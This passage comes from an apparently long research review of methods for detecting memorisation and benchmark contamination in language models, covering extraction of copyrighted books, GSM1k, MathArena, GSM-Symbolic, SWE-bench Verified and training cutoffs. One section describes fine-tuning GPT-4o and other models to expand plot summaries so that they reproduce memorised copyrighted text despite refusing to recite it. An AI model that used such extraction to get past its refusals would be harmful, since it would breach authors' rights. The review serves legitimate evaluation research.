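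A book from after the cutoff is an imperfect control because it can quote older text. *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" and *The Hunger Games* itself. A model that has memorised the poem gives those lines a very high probability, which would raise the threshold and hide real memorisation in the earlier book. The team searched the web for the origin of the highest-scoring passages, checked each one manually, and removed those that came from earlier sources.

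Quotations in a control therefore favour the developer. In the Wikipedia experiment, 12 of the 5,000 newer passages contained older text. Removing those 12 passages raised the estimated share of memorised passages from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest setting. In the book study, however, the team removed quotations from the control books but not from the earlier ones. If *We Were Eight Years in Power* quotes a famous speech, memory of the speech counts towards coverage of the book.

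The Finder pair is the most useful for interpreting a negative result. *Killer Instinct* was in the training data, yet only one of its passages scored above the threshold. A model could therefore have been trained on a book even if a test finds no trace of it.

An outsider testing a closed model would also recover far less text than these coverage figures suggest. They would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of obtaining a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹. At a thousand requests a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With 100,000 attempts per passage, the covered share of *The Da Vinci Code* falls from 68.5% to 12.3%, or 18.7% if up to five tokens may differ. To compute the smaller probabilities, an investigator needs the model's token probabilities for text that the investigator supplies.

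For population studies like the one on Wikipedia, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues make the comparison a formal test by ranking the suspect passage among the control passages. This resembles the rank test for random canaries, where a random draw guarantees a fair comparison. Without that draw, fairness depends on the controls being as predictable as the suspect passage would have been if the model had not seen it.

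### The dispute over fine-tuned models

Models that refuse to recite a book may still have memorised it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tried to extract such text by fine-tuning GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose in an author's style. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. They reported that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, including single passages of more than 460 words.

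The argument that this text came from earlier training relies on experiments that varied the fine-tuning data. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by 32 other authors, which they could not have learned from Murakami. In a test on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories recovered much less text. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues conclude that training on text like Woolf's, which the models had almost certainly seen before, reactivates their memory of other books.

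In September 2026 Cooper, one of the researchers behind the other extraction studies, published a critique titled *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026). Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine extraction but objects to the percentages. The study counts a word in the book as covered if it belongs to any run of five matching words in any output, and it generated 100 outputs for every passage. A book of 300 passages would yield 30,000 outputs, or roughly 12 million words. In that much text, a five-word phrase with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring at any given point would appear about twelve times.

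The summaries may also give away part of the answer. Each is about half as long as the passage, names the characters and keeps the events in order. The study discounts runs of five or more words that also appear in the summary, but a model can assemble a matching phrase from words scattered through the summary. In Cooper's invented example, the summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a walk down to a marsh, and the model writes an eight-word phrase identical to one in the book.

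The study did not run books from after the cutoff through the whole procedure, which is the obvious check. Its test with machine-written stories changes the fine-tuning data, but the model had probably still seen the book being tested. That test also reveals a problem with the coverage measure. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on those stories raised its coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* from 6.3% to 19.4%, but its longest matching passage stayed at 18 words.

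Another version of the study answers part of the critique because it breaks down coverage by match length, which Cooper had found missing. Where the fine-tuning and test authors differed, average coverage was 48.5%, but 77% of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words. Only 5.6% were in matches of at least 50 words, which is roughly 3% of an average book. Some cases are far above average. With GPT-4o, for example, matches of at least 50 words cover 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

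The same version estimates chance coverage by comparing a book with outputs that the models wrote for an unrelated book, which gives an average of 11.1%. This is well below 48.5%, but it is probably too low as a baseline, because the models wrote those outputs from summaries of a different story, without the right names and events.

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues checked for leakage from the summaries across 73,170 passage-model pairs. They found almost no correlation between the length of the longest match and how much of the passage its summary contained, which is good evidence that leakage does not produce the long matches. This does not establish how many of the five-word matches, which make up most of the coverage, come from the summaries.

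The study shows that fine-tuning can release long memorised passages, and on a large scale for a book like *Coraline*. But its average coverage figures do not measure how much of a book a model has memorised. A direct test would be easy to design, since the study already includes *The Hunger Games* and *The Da Vinci Code*. A later book in each series, *Sunrise on the Reaping* and *The Secret of Secrets*, appeared after the stated cutoffs of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the later books scored 15%, most of the reported coverage could still be attributed to memorisation, but if they scored 40%, little of it could.

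### From a passage to its source

Even when extraction is undisputed, it does not show where the developer got the text. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues took the 50 longest passages from each book and searched for them in two web collections totaling about 8 trillion tokens. About 90% of the passages longer than 150 words appeared verbatim in neither collection. Because 80 of the 81 books were in Books3 or LibGen, the team sees strong circumstantial evidence that some of the models were trained on complete pirated copies.

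But when the search ignored capitals and punctuation, only about 13% of those long passages were missing, so most of them were on the open web in slightly different form. More popular books also had higher coverage (the rank correlation between coverage and number of Goodreads ratings was 0.70), as one would expect if quotations and unofficial copies contributed. A book's presence in a pirated collection shows that a company could have obtained it there.

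A recovered passage also does not necessarily show how much of a work the developer used. Except for the four books that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced almost in full, Ahmed and colleagues claim only that the passages they recovered were in the training data. A recovered chapter might come from a free sample, and *We Were Eight Years in Power* collects essays that *The Atlantic* had already published. If a model continued the newspaper's 2021 article for 200 words from its first sentence, the newspaper could be confident that those words were in the training data in some form. To show that they came from its own site, the newspaper would need a detail that the reprints lack, such as a misspelling that other sites had corrected.

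Most articles will never become probable enough to extract. In the OLMo 2 experiment by Banaei and colleagues, a single exposure added 0.022 nats per token, which makes a 50-token passage about three times as probable. If the model's chance of writing the passage was 10⁻⁴⁰ before, it is 3 × 10⁻⁴⁰ afterwards. Thirty-two copies added 0.73 nats per token, which multiplies the probability by nearly 10¹⁶. Extraction therefore works for famous books with many copies, but it will almost always fail for an article that appeared once, whether or not the developer trained on it.

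## Old and new questions in capability benchmarks

A recovered passage can show that a developer trained a model on a text. For a benchmark, the more important issue is whether that training raised the model's score. The usual approach compares accuracy on old questions, which the model may have trained on, with accuracy on new ones, which it cannot have trained on. If A is accuracy, the contamination estimate is

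G = A(old) − A(new).

An investigator with text-only access can compute G, because she needs only right and wrong answers. But G measures contamination only if the old and new questions are equally hard. These two invented models have the same gap for different reasons:

| Model | Old questions | New questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the old questions, which are as hard as the new ones | 80% (70% without that training) | 70% | 10 points |
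| Trained on neither set, and the new questions are harder | 80% | 70% | 10 points |

Comparing a benchmark's training questions with its test questions is also unreliable, because the two sets may differ in difficulty, as the audit of dataset inference by Zarzecki and colleagues suggested.

### GSM1k, a newly written match for GSM8K

OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, in 2021, so any later model may have trained on it. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write a matching set, GSM1k, without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve and wrote a new one that took that many. The team estimated the number of steps by counting the calculator annotations in GSM8K's published solutions. Of the 2,108 new problems,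 1,375 passed review, which included a second person solving each one without seeing the answer. The team then dropped 170 of these so that the answers would be similar in size to GSM8K's, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

Three checks suggested that the match was good. People who tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen people given 15 minutes for each set solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets. But these checks would miss a small mismatch. The difference in solving speed has a standard error of about 0.4 problems, or a tenth of the average, and the two older models are much weaker than the models being tested.

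Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, so it had not merely memorised answers.

In an earlier version of the study, with 1,250 problems, the largest drop was 13%. For the final version, the team raised the limit on answer length from 256 to 1,000 tokens because some models had been cut off before finishing their reasoning. This probably explains part of the change. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) raised the limit from 320 to 768 tokens and accepted a second answer format, and Qwen2.5-7B's score on 200 GSM8K problems rose from 71% to 93%. A tight limit can create a gap by itself if one set of questions prompts longer answers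 than the other.

Memory of the questions explains only part of the GSM1k results. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest gaps assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a reward model that scores reasoning steps, and Zhang, Da and colleagues suspect that the reward model passed on information about GSM8K solutions. The Llemma models, whose developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data, had almost no gap. A developer can also raise a score without training on the questions, for example by collecting similar problems or by releasing whichever checkpoint does best on the benchmark.

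GSM1k is now mainly of historical interest. Its results cover models from 2024 or earlier, and the team promised to publish the problems by June 2025, after which new models could train on them. Later work has used new questions that appear on a regular schedule, or has altered old questions and measured how much scores fall.

### Questions with dates, and a second comparison

Mathematics contests supply new questions every year. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on contest problems within hours or days of publication, and has so far tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions. Problems published before a model's training cutoff form the old set, and later ones form the new set. If contamination inflates scores, accuracy should be lower on the new set, but harder contests after the cutoff would have the same effect.

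Human results give some idea of how much the difficulty changed between editions of an exam. Balunovic and colleagues used them to compare models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a qualifying exam for the US high-school olympiad. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model scores 60% on the 2025 exam, and that score ranks as high among human contestants as 65% did in 2024. The model should then have scored about 65% on the 2024 exam. If it scored 80%, the excess is 15 points. Many real models had an excess of 10 to 20 points, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, had an excess of about 40. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent contest.

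The team takes the AIME results as strong signs of contamination. But an excess of 10 points is only three of the exam's 30 problems. If the 2024 exam happened to include a few more problems that are easier for models than for people, every model would show an excess. QwQ-Preview-32B's excess of 40 points is harder to explain this way, because other models took the same exam.

Some of the new questions may also not be entirely new. The team found eight of the 2025 AIME problems, mostly easier ones, online in a similar form. This overlap can only make contamination look smaller, because it helps models on the questions they are not supposed to have seen.

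A model with an earlier cutoff can replace the human contestants. Suppose the old questions appeared after one model's cutoff but before another's, and the new questions appeared after both. The *difference-in-differences* is the later model's gap minus the earlier model's gap:

D = [A_late(old) − A_late(new)] − [A_early(old) − A_early(new)].

| Model (invented scores) | Old questions | New questions | Gap |
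|---|---|---|---|
| Late cutoff, may have trained on the old questions | 75% | 60% | 15 points |
| Early cutoff, trained on neither set | 58% | 48% | 10 points |

The early model's gap can only reflect difficulty, so difficulty probably accounts for 10 of the late model's 15 points too, which leaves a D of 5 points. This assumes that the harder questions lower both models' scores by the same number of points. A model that solves almost nothing cannot lose much when the questions get harder. If the early model scored only 4% and 2%, its gap would be 2 points and D would be 13, although the questions and the late model had not changed.

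This problem is common because newer models are usually both more capable and more exposed. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, grouped models by whether they came out before or after a benchmark. In a set of 12 models and 11 benchmarks, nine benchmarks had no model old enough to be unexposed. In a larger set of 69 models, the few unexposed ones were old and weak, and the estimated effect of exposure on GSM8K scores changed sign depending on how they weighted the results. They got a stable estimate only after choosing a benchmark for which the exposed and unexposed models overlapped in ability.

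The best comparison would use models built to the same recipe with different data cutoffs. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) uses such a series, PIT-4B, whose data dates are known. Because the benchmarks came out in different years, the study compares the change after each release with the change on other benchmarks over the same period. If copies of a benchmark had spread across the web and helped the models, the loss on the correct answers should have fallen after its release. It did not fall (the estimate was +0.016), and accuracy on one group of questions went down slightly. This is good evidence against a large effect in these models, but not in closed models, whose developers may collect far more benchmark material.

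### Rewritten and renumbered questions

An investigator can alter old questions instead of waiting for new ones. She can change either the wording or the numbers in a question and keep the other fixed. If the model relied on memory of the original, its accuracy should fall.

The best-known example is GSM-Symbolic, which researchers at Apple published in October 2024. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and created 50 versions of the set with different details. Accuracy was lower on these versions than on the originals. The commentary *Towards more rigorous evaluations* describes the drop as a possible sign of contamination. But a model with fragile skills would also do worse, even if it had never trained on the original problems. For example, its method may work with small round numbers and fail with awkward ones.

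The alteration can also change what a question means. When Apple's team added a supposedly irrelevant clause to each problem, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a repeat of this test with GPT-4o and two newer Claude models. Apple had not released its altered problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems. Accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then classified only 117 of the new clauses as irrelevant. One rejected clause said that three of a player's baskets had been reclassified from three-pointers to two-pointers, which could easily change the points total.

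On the 117 remaining problems, accuracy fell by at most 2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The filter may have favoured clauses that are easy to ignore, and the sample may be too small to detect a small drop. Even so, much of the original drop probably came from models using information that a reasonable reader might also have used.

To interpret a drop, the investigator needs to know how much rewording alone lowers the score of a model that never trained on the question. Xiao and Cheng estimated this from Llama 2 models that they treated as clean. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most plausible ending for a short text, rewording lowered these models' accuracy by about 21 points. After subtracting the clean models' gap on each benchmark, they found that models deliberately fine-tuned on test questions had an average advantage of 18.7 points on the original wording.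 Two models fine-tuned only on the official training questions had an advantage of −1.2 points, so the method did not produce a false positive for them.

Outsiders have no uncontaminated version of a closed model to use as a baseline. In a study of 47 public models, Xiao and Cheng used the median model instead, which hides any contamination that most models share. Rewording the questions hardly changed the order of the models (rank correlation 0.997), so the ranking may be reliable even if all the scores are too high.

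Opoku and Banahene use clean questions instead of a clean model. For each of 200 GSM8K problems, they prepared two rewrites with the same numbers and answer. The gap between the original and the rewrites is

Δ = τ + b,

where τ is the effect of exposure and b is the cost of rewriting. To estimate b, they wrote 60 problems that had never been public, rewrote those in the same way, and measured the gap again. OLMo-2-7B scored 72.0% on the original GSM8K problems and 70.5% on the rewrites, a gap of 1.5 points. On the private problems, its gap was 1.7 points, so nothing was left to attribute to exposure.

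On GSM8K and the science benchmark ARC, none of the five open models tested showed an advantage that could be attributed to exposure. This is weak reassurance because the private set was small. In simulations, the rule for declaring contamination detected a true 10-point advantage on GSM8K only 5% of the time.

### Contamination that carries over to rewrites

A more basic limitation is that comparing original problems with rewrites can miss most of the effect of contamination. Opoku and Banahene deliberately contaminated four models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters by fine-tuning them on the original wording of 100 of the 200 GSM8K problems. Compared with the other 100, accuracy on the leaked problems rose by 25 points on the original wording and by 19 points on rewrites that the models had never seen. Comparing originals with rewrites would show only the 6-point difference and miss about 76%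 of the effect (interval 50% to 113%).

ARC is an even clearer case. Its questions are multiple-choice, and the rewrites changed each question but kept its answer options. The table shows StableLM-2-1.6B's accuracy before and after fine-tuning on the leaked questions.

| Questions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked, original wording | 46% | 100% | +54 |
| Leaked, rewritten | 42% | 98% | +56 |
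| Not leaked, original wording | 40% | 45% | +5 |
| Not leaked, rewritten | 40% | 45% | +5 |

The difference-in-differences is 49 points for the original wording and 51 for the rewrites. Comparing the two wordings after training would show a gap of 2 points and miss nearly all the contamination, because a memorised answer helps equally with both. Rewording the options as well reduced the effect to 24 points, which is still large.

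An earlier attempt at this experiment failed because the leaked text gave the letter of the right answer, but the scoring compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. Training on the leaked questions therefore lowered accuracy on them by 18 points, while accuracy on the other questions rose by 4 points. A positive control has to leak the questions in a form that can help the model on the test.

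Another controlled experiment seems to contradict these results. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text with up to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems. Models trained on the most copies answered almost all the original problems correctly. But the largest model solved at most 0.04% of the problems when the team reworded them or changed the numbers.

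The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the models differed in ability. Without contamination, these tiny models solved almost no problems, so they could only recite solutions. Opoku and Banahene's models could already do some mathematics, and may have linked an answer to the content of a problem as well as its wording. Closed models are far more capable than either group, so the carry-over result probably applies better to them. However, nobody has measured the carry-over at that scale.

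The MATH experiment also shows that exposure to a test set can have little effect on scores. A single copy of the test set in the training data noticeably lowered the models' loss on it, but accuracy hardly changed with up to 10 copies and rose sharply at around 100. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up roughly 2% of the largest model's training data. A membership test based on loss could therefore detect exposure that barely changed the score.

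Schaeffer and colleagues found that memorised solutions were sensitive to temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by a factor of up to 40 at 1,000 copies, but by only about 2 at 10 copies or fewer. This difference suggests a contamination test that needs no new questions, but *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* notes that many reasoning models run only at temperature 1.

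### Near-duplicates in meaning

Developers usually remove benchmark questions from their training data by searching for shared sequences of words. That search misses paraphrases, translations and independently written versions of a question. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such near-duplicates in the published training data of Olmo 3, a later open model from the Allen Institute. They converted 1% of the pretraining data and all the post-training data into vectors that represent meaning. For each benchmark question, they took the 100 training texts with the most similar vectors and had a language model judge whether any posed the same problem.

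They found at least one near-duplicate for all 257 problems in MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks, and for 77.5% of 468 competitive programming problems from CodeForces. They also found exact copies of about half the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark that Olmo 3's developers use for evaluation. The MBPP figure is not very surprising, since any large collection of code will contain many solutions to beginners' exercises. The language model also counted a text as a duplicate if it contained the benchmark problem or formed part of it.

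To measure the effect, the team fine-tuned Olmo 3 on a stronger model's worked solutions to half of a benchmark, then tested it on both halves. MuSR consists of murder mysteries that require several steps of reasoning.

| Benchmark and training material | Before | Half used in training | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| MuSR, near-duplicates with small changes | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
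| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| MBPP, near-duplicates in Python | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% |

For MuSR, an investigator who used the other half as the control would find a gap of 0.6 points, although the training had raised both scores by more than 21 points. The model had evidently learned to handle this type of puzzle, but the new skill was narrow, because its score on another set of detective puzzles barely moved. Controls made of new questions written in the style of an old benchmark, such as GSM1k, have the same weakness. They can show whether a model depends on particular questions, but not whether it has practised one type of question so much that its score overstates its general ability.

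In a more realistic test, the team fine-tuned Olmo 3 on 10,000 examples, 5% of which were near-duplicates of MuSR questions. The model scored 66.4% on the questions with near-duplicates and 54.4% on the rest, compared with 50.0% for a model fine-tuned only on clean data. The first increase is clear, but the second is small for a test with 125 questions. When the team repeated the test with Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the questions without near-duplicates was no higher than with clean data.

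### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs. Each of its 500 tasks gives the model a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and the project's code as it was before the fix. A solution succeeds if it passes tests that the model cannot see. Developers reported scores on this benchmark for most new models until February 2026, when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that they stop.

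One reason was that many tests were faulty. OpenAI had software engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious problems in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details missing from the bug report, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that were not in the report. The 59.4% rate applies only to these harder tasks, but the faulty ones, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the whole benchmark.

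These faults also made contamination easier to notice. A model that passes a test by guessing a name the task doesn't state has probably seen the fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added it around version 4.1.

OpenAI then tested whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized the tasks. For each task, GPT-5 received the bug report, the true fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to get the tested model to reproduce what it had memorized. One judge model rated how much task-specific information each reply contained. Another checked whether GPT-5's questions had revealed too much, and staff reviewed the strongest cases by hand. All three models reproduced parts of some fixes or bug reports. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the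 task's ID.

Reproducing text from an identification number is strong evidence of exposure, but other examples are weaker. GPT-5.2 supplied a two-line fix after a hint that the function should not query the database when the username is missing, and a good programmer could write much the same lines from that hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code, but the comment was in the public project before the fix, so the model could have learned it without training on the benchmark.

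OpenAI does not report what share of the tasks each model had memorised or estimate how many points memorisation added to the scores. Running the same 15-turn procedure on bugs fixed after each model's cutoff would be a useful negative control. The closest comparison is with SWE-bench Pro, the newer benchmark that OpenAI recommended as a replacement. Using the same procedure there, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix. The evidence supports OpenAI's decision to stop using SWE-bench Verified, since either faulty tests or exposure would make small differences between high scores hard to interpret.

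### "Predicting" events that have already happened

Forecasting poses a version of the same problem. The best way to test a forecaster is to ask about the future and wait, but this can take months or years. Researchers therefore often use a *backtest*, in which they pretend it is some past date and ask the model to predict events that have since happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answers can leak to the model.

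The most obvious explanation for a correct answer about an event is that the model trained on articles about it. Choosing events after the stated cutoff is meant to prevent this, but stated cutoffs are unreliable. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 said it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When told its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The researchers note that newspapers had already discussed a November meeting in October, so the model may have guessed the day.

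Search results are another source of leaks, because many forecasting systems look up news before answering. In one search limited to pages from January to September 2024, a page supposedly published in January mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize that Nihon Hidankyo won in October. Even correctly dated pages can leak information through their ranking. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the pandemic. Removing pages that mention later events does not prevent leaks through ranking. A fixed archive with a simple word-matching search would be safer, though probably less useful to the forecaster.

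The choice of questions can reveal answers too. Suppose a researcher in 2025 reuses a question from 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" A yes could not be confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100, so if the question already has an answer in 2025, that answer must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another had this kind of flaw. Researchers can avoid it by using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test.

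Questions written from later news articles have a further bias, because newspapers report what happened more often than what did not. One dataset included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular street in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Simple classifiers answered more than 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly by exploiting shortcuts in the questions. Because they did no forecasting, they served as a blind baseline.

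Comparing events before and after the cutoff does not remove these problems. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) reports such a comparison for GPT-4.1 predicting research topics. Its success rate was 74.4% for the earlier periods and 72.8% for the later ones, a difference of 1.6 points with an interval from −5.3 to 8.5. The earlier and later periods also differed in the number of papers and possibly in the difficulty of the topics, so according to the paper, even this interval does not limit how large the effect of contamination could be. Easier later topics, for instance, could have hidden a real advantage on the earlier ones.

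### Perfect scores

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the gap between old and new questions can be no larger than 100% − A(new). A model that gets 95% of new questions right can have a gap of at most 5 points. This weakens the finding that the leading models showed little or no drop on GSM1k. By June 2024, the best models were scoring above 95% on GSM8K and about as well on the new problems, so contamination could have raised their scores only slightly.

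Contests are reaching the same limit. In tests by Balunovic and colleagues, the best model scored 38% at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and two AI systems scored 100% at the 2026 Olympiad. A perfect score on new problems is strong evidence of ability, so similar scores on older problems can be explained without contamination. But it doesn't show whether a system was exposed to the older problems, because one that had memorised every previous Olympiad would still show no gap between its scores on old and new problems.

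The limit also distorts the difference-in-differences. Suppose a new contest is harder than the old one. A weaker model with an early cutoff scores 70% on the old problems and 60% on the new ones, while a stronger model with a later cutoff scores 100% on both. The stronger model's score drops by 0 points and the weaker model's by 10, so the estimate is 0 − 10 = −10 points, as if training on the old problems had made the stronger model worse at them.

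## Unknown cutoffs, post-training and model changes

Date splits, fresh contest problems and backtests depend on knowing when a model's training data end. Outsiders must get that date from the developer or estimate it. They also need the model to stay the same while they test it, but providers sometimes change their models without announcing it.

### What a stated cutoff means

"Cutoff" can refer to either of two dates, and Anthropic has published both. Its *training data cutoff* is the end of the period that the data cover, and its *reliable knowledge cutoff* is the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these were July 2025 and January 2025. A gap is natural because people go on writing about an event for months after it happens, so data that end in July contain little about June. An investigator who needs text that was not in the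 training data must use the later date, the training data cutoff.

Anthropic's own pages show how easily readers could confuse the two. The table compares Anthropic's *Models overview*, as it stood in April 2026, with a support page, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*

| Model | Reliable knowledge cutoff | Training data cutoff | "Trained on data up until", support page |
|---|---|---|---|
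| Claude Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | January 2026 | January 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | January 2026 | August 2025 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | July 2025 | July 2025 |

For Sonnet 4.6, the support page gives the reliable knowledge date as if it were the end of the training data. An investigator who relied on it might choose articles from autumn 2025 as non-members, although Anthropic could have trained the model on them.

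By late October 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* gave a single date, June 2026, for all four current models, and referred readers to the company's Transparency Hub for the two kinds of cutoff. OpenAI's *Compare models* gives one "knowledge cutoff" per model, 18 May 2026 for its most capable model and 1 June 2026 for its everyday one, but does not specify which kind of cutoff this is.

Researchers also copy dates wrongly. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) lists early 2025 as the stated cutoff of Claude Opus 4.7, about a year before the date Anthropic gives. The error probably did little harm, because the forecasting questions closed in September 2026 or later, but it would have spoiled a test on events from the second half of 2025.

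Paleka and colleagues suggest using the model's release date instead, because a developer cannot train a model on text that does not yet exist. This is safer, but as Zhang and colleagues note, it works only if the developer has not updated the model since its release.

### Different dates inside one collection

Even an accurate cutoff gives only the date of the newest training data. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) define a model's *effective cutoff* for a source as the date of the version that the model matches best. They measured several open models' perplexity on monthly versions of 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023. A model's effective cutoff is the month with the lowest average perplexity.

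Models trained only on the Pile best matched Wikipedia as it stood in March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that collection. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model best matched Wikipedia from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023. A web crawl made in 2023 still collects many old copies of pages, and deduplication misses copies that differ slightly.

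The developers of Falcon excluded wikipedia.org from their web collection, but the collection still contained Wikipedia pages copied by other sites. As a result, a model trained only on that collection had an effective cutoff of around January 2020.

Text written after a model's effective cutoff is not necessarily safe to use as a control, because the model may still have trained on it. RedPajama's effective cutoff was 2019, but its training data contained later text. The method for estimating the cutoff finds which version of a text dominates the training data, so it can miss later versions, and it needs token probabilities. A model's knowledge of current facts can be just as uneven. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) asked OLMo 2 models about 18 facts that change regularly, such as who holds an office, and the answers did not point clearly to one year.

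### Measuring a cutoff with questions

With text-only access, an investigator can ask about dated events and look for the point where the answers get worse. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven a week. Another model marked each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm looked for sudden drops in the average score. The table compares these drops with the developer's stated cutoff and with the date the model gave when asked.

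| Model | Stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| GPT-4o Mini | October 2023 | October 2021 | February and September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March and June 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

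Models' own answers about their training cutoffs are unreliable. Even the stated dates can depend on who reports them. *Re-Search* (2026), for example, gives June 2024 for GPT-OSS-120B.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that two drops may mark two stages of training. For Claude Sonnet 4, this would mean a first stage ending in early 2023 and partial updates after that. But at least eleven models from nine developers have a drop in the same two weeks of February 2023, and nine developers are unlikely to have ended a training stage at the same time. A change in the questions or in the news they cover is a more likely cause, although some models, including GPT-4o, have no drop in those weeks.

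Marking errors and lucky guesses add noise to tests of a model's cutoff. One model scored full marks on 20 (7.9%) of 252 questions about events after its cutoff. A few correct answers about recent events are therefore poor evidence that the training data extend that far.

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, use 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts that became public between January 2023 and September 2026, 200 for each month. Every month has the same mix of topics, sources and languages, which should keep difficulty steadier. They fit a curve with three parts to a model's accuracy A in month m:

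- A(m) = h up to month s
- A(m) = h − (h − l) · (m − s)/(b − s) between months s and b
- A(m) = l from month b onwards

Here h is the high level, l the low level, and b the estimated boundary. If a model gets 60% right until January, then falls steadily to 35% in May and stays there, the boundary is May. To check how precise the estimated date is, Li and colleagues resample the data 1,000 times and call the date tight if the central 90% of the estimates span at most six months.

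The low level can be above the 25% expected from guessing. In the example, the extra 10 points might come from questions that a well-informed model can guess or from a small amount of later training data. The boundary marks where the model's knowledge becomes sparse, so text published just after it is not a safe control.

The training cutoff of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, is uncertain. *Re-Search* reports that the developer says in its summary that some of the data were collected no later than about May 2025, and that an outside audit of the model's behaviour estimated a cutoff of July 2025.

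### Later data and refusals

Post-training can add text from after the main cutoff. OpenAI said in its GPT-4 technical report (2023) that both the pretraining and post-training data contained a small amount of material from after September 2021, when most of the pretraining data ended. GPT-3.5 Turbo has the same stated cutoff, and Pęzik and colleagues measured drops in September 2021 and April 2022, which would fit a small amount of later data.

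Companies may also train on what users send them. Anthropic (2026) says the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include feedback, bug reports and data that users have explicitly allowed it to use. An unpublished draft therefore can't be assumed to be a non-member if a journalist pasted it into a chatbot.

Refusals cause a different problem. If a is the share of questions that the model answers and q is the share of those answers that are correct, its overall accuracy is

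A = a · q.

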